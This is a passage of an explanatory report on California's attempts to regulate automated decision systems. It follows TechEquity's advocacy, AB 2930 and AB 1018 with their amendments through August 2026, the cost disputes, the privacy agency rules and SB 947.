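The federal inquiry produced only advice for employers, but TechEquity was lobbying in Sacramento for binding rules to protect renters and patients as well as workers. In 2024 it backed Assembly Bill 2930, by Democratic Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of San Ramon. According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New 'Code' of Conduct*, the bill would have required AI developers to assess the impact of their systems and send the results to the Civil Rights Department, which enforces the state's discrimination laws. It would also have outlawed the use of discriminatory AI in areas such as housing, finance and health care, with a fine of $25,000 per violation.

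Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the technology companies that lobbied against Bauer-Kahan's bill. So did nearly 100 companies from other industries, including Pfizer, Blue Shield of California and the dating app company Bumble. The Senate Appropriations Committee then narrowed the bill to employment, where two state agencies were already drafting rules, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it.

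Gordon said the failure was one reason there were still "gaping holes" in California's regulation of AI. She said the state needed laws on "discrimination, disclosure, transparency, and which use cases deserve a ban" for the harm they had done. By then she had co-organized a working group on AI with privacy, labor and human rights groups.

Gordon was happier about two other bills that had just passed, which she considered important progress. Senate Bill 892 set standards for government contracts for AI services. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most advanced models test whether those models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Some critics of AI thought SB 1047 was a distraction. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research institute complained that legislators had focused too much on existential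 risk and too little on discrimination. Gordon supported rules on catastrophic risk as well as everyday harm, though there is no evidence that she campaigned for SB 1047.

Newsom vetoed both bills that September. He objected to SB 1047 partly because it didn't account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, the uses AB 2930 had addressed.

### Assembly Bill 1018

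Bauer-Kahan tried again in February 2025 with Assembly Bill 1018. This time TechEquity was a co-sponsor, along with SEIU California, the state branch of Gordon's old union. (In Sacramento, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it.)

The new bill covered software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision. This was broader than AB 2930's "controlling factor" standard and would probably have covered even a landlord who looks briefly at a tenant's score before reading the file.

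The bill gave separate duties to developers, who make the software, and deployers, who use it to make decisions about people. Those duties shrank a great deal over 16 months. The table compares the April 2025 text, summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), with the last text, dated 28 August 2026, from CalMatters' *AB 1018*.

| | April 2025 | 28 August 2026 |
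|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | 14 areas, including work, housing, health care, criminal justice and elections | Seven areas: work, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance and government benefits or services |
| Testing by developers | Yearly evaluations of accuracy and discriminatory effects, checked by outside auditors | None; developers must give deployers instructions and technical information |
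| Notice before the decision | Written notice and a chance to opt out | A notice, which can be a general one on a website; no opt-out |
| Notice after the decision | Within five days | Within 30 days, and only if the outcome is adverse |
| Correction and appeal | After any covered decision | Only after an adverse outcome, and only if the deployer has more than 25 employees |
| Enforcement | Attorney General, public prosecutors, Civil Rights Department and Labor Commissioner | Attorney General only, usually after the violator has had 60 days to fix the problem |

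### One rental application

A large property company might reject a renter because a screening company mistook the renter for someone who was once evicted and assigned a low score.

The April 2025 text would have required the screening company to test the score every year. If the score was likely to mark down Black applicants more often, the company would have had to document this, whether it was necessary, and whether there were alternatives. The property company would have had to tell the renter about the score in advance, and the renter could have refused to be scored. The renter would have received a second notice within five days of the rejection, and could then have corrected the record and appealed. If the correction changed the result, the company would have had 30 days to remedy the rejection.

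The August 2026 text does not require anyone to test the score, and it lets the company give advance notice on its website. After rejecting a renter, the company has 30 days to explain what part the score played and how to ask for details. The renter can then find out where the data came from, which factors counted most and whether a person reviewed the result. The renter can also learn who runs the software, which hardly any renters in TechEquity's survey knew.

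But the company had another 30 business days to answer a request for correction. If it used both deadlines in full, about ten weeks would pass, and someone else would probably be living in the apartment. If the company found it infeasible to reverse its decision, the bill only required it to explain why and offer to delete the renter's data. The renter would at least know about the mistake before applying elsewhere.

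Many renters would have had less protection than this. In TechEquity's survey, more than half of the landlords had four units or fewer, and few landlords that small can have more than 25 employees. Landlords with 25 or fewer employees would have had to give applicants a notice, but would not have had to offer a correction or appeal. Landlords who used only an ordinary credit score would have had none of these duties.

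Employers also did not have to explain a rejection to job applicants if the software had sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications", meaning genuine requirements of the job. Ranking résumés is one of the most familiar uses of such software, so a broad reading of that phrase would have exempted many of the decisions that applicants most want explained.

### The pause and the missed deadline

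The Assembly passed AB 1018 on 2 June 2025 by 50 votes to 16, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*, and two Senate committees approved it that summer. On 5 September, senators exempted generative AI systems and eased some of its duties, according to the California Legislature's *Automated decision systems* (2025). A week later Bauer-Kahan announced a pause until 2026 to talk to the governor's office and the bill's opponents, who numbered more than 70. The Senate made the bill inactive the next day.

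Gordon commented twice. In a statement in the *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office, Gordon, already listed as chief advocacy officer, called the protections "simple". Companies would have to test their tools for bias and tell people when AI played a role in critical decisions about them. She added that the "massive industry opposition" showed how important the bill was. This argument is weak because a badly drafted bill would also attract opposition, and the critics included the policymaking body for the state's courts.

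In the article that LAist republished, Gordon said she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill AB 1018 in the Senate that week than any other AI bill. She thought the bill could have passed anyway, and that technology companies might use their "unlimited amount of money" to fight it the following year.

The bill came back on 21 August 2026, ten days before the end of the session, without the developers' bias assessments or the outside audits. Only one of the two protections Gordon had called simple was left, the duty to inform people. After more amendments on 28 August, the bill was ready for a final Senate vote on 30 August. Its record ends there and shows no vote. The *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, lists it as dead because it missed the deadline.

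Gordon has made no known public statement about the August amendments or the bill's failure. Her known statements from 2026 are about surveillance pricing.

### Cost and breadth

Government bodies gave the most alarming cost estimates. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described the cost to local agencies as "possibly in the hundreds of millions of dollars annually". Counties would have to review tools they used for hiring, permits, case management and much else, then pay for notices, appeals, audits and training. The committee thought state agencies together might face similar costs. The University of California's health system estimated initial costs of $42 million and ongoing costs of about $24 million.

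These estimates depend heavily on what counts as an automated decision system, which the agencies disagreed about. The State Water Board feared that the definition could include Excel workbooks. The prison department said it used no such systems, but listed several tools for assessing offenders that might qualify and could be expensive. The California Department of Technology had reported that no state agency used a high-risk automated system at all. Bauer-Kahan said the estimates surprised her, because CalMatters had found that state agencies did not use these systems widely. Her objection was reasonable, but if the agencies made little use of these systems, the bill would also have changed less in state government than its supporters hoped.

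The Judicial Council of California also objected. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the council estimated the cost at $200 million to $300 million a year and warned that judges could lose tools that help them decide whom to release before trial. Nonprofits and universities make some of these tools and have little financial reason to pay for new tests. If they withdrew the tools, the council argued, defendants could spend longer in jail.

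The final text addressed much of this by dropping criminal justice from the list of decisions, excluding spreadsheets and removing the audits. It also exempted most health care providers from every requirement except advance notice, unless the decision concerned a job or a patient's financial assistance. The 2025 estimates are therefore a poor guide to what the 2026 version would have cost.

Business groups objected more to the bill's breadth. In CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a coalition complained that the bill regulated low-risk software and businesses of every size. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) still listed scope as the main problem. CalChamber wanted the bill to cover only tools that replace people in important decisions, not those that "merely assist" them.

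The Chamber's rule would make the law cheaper and easier to follow, since it would exempt many harmless tools that only assist people. But most landlords in TechEquity's California survey said they looked at each case themselves. Under the rule, all of them could say that the software only assisted them, even if they paid little attention to the rest of the file.

Banks and credit unions argued that the law already forbids them to discriminate. The sponsors replied with examples of discrimination that had happened anyway, such as lending models twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. The best argument for the bill came from Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a UC Berkeley researcher who has audited algorithms for discrimination. She told CalMatters that people cannot contest a decision without knowing that software was involved. She also doubted that state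 agencies had the resources to enforce the bill.

The August amendments did not win over the business groups. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), the Orange County Business Council called them "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed, citing the risk of lawsuits and another set of compliance rules. CalChamber argued that only the Attorney General should enforce the law and that businesses should get 60 days to fix violations. The text of 28 August included both changes but kept the notices and the rights to correction and appeal, which the Chamber's second priority was to remove. By then those rights were most of what remained of the bill. Gordon had said in 2025 that the two sides disagreed about whether the tools should face "basic scrutiny of testing and informing the public". A year later the bill no longer required testing,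 but the two sides still disagreed about informing the public.

### What took effect

Two sets of state rules survived. One set, the Civil Rights Department's regulations, took effect in October 2025 and applies existing discrimination law to software used in employment. Employers must keep records from this software for four years. These regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did.

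The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules also cover housing, lending, education and health care. From January 2027, a business that lets software make a significant decision must tell people beforehand and explain the decision on request. In most cases it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person. The rules apply only where software replaces or nearly replaces human judgment, which is roughly the limit CalChamber wanted for AB 1018. Unlike TechEquity's 2023 recommendations, they set a standard for human involvement. The reviewer must understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision, so a landlord who just clicks "approve" would not count as human involvement. Most small landlords are not covered, however, because the rules apply only to businesses subject to the state's privacy law.

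The third measure is Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 after vetoing a different version the year before. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as its sponsor, and there is no evidence that Gordon worked on it. The unions had leverage that TechEquity lacked. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that labor leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of the nine.

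SB 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated decision system. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that it also covers employers who rely "primarily" on one. In that case, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer must then notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data it used. This makes it harder for a manager to just sign off on the software's recommendation, but it also raises the question of when reliance becomes "primary". CalChamber had complained that the bill's standards were undefined, and may prove right on this point.

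The law gives TechEquity part of what it asked for in 2023, but TechEquity's proposed ban also covered pay and promotion. The law might help the rater who received warnings for working below the average pace, if a warning counts as discipline, but it would not help the transcriber who lost 500 files, because that worker lost pay, not a job. TechEquity also wanted employers to tell workers about such systems before using them and to send impact assessments to government agencies, but neither duty appears in Tobey and colleagues' account of the law.

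Assembly Bill 1883, also backed by unions, comes close to another of TechEquity's requests, a ban on unproven or high-risk technologies. It stops employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions, except for safety.
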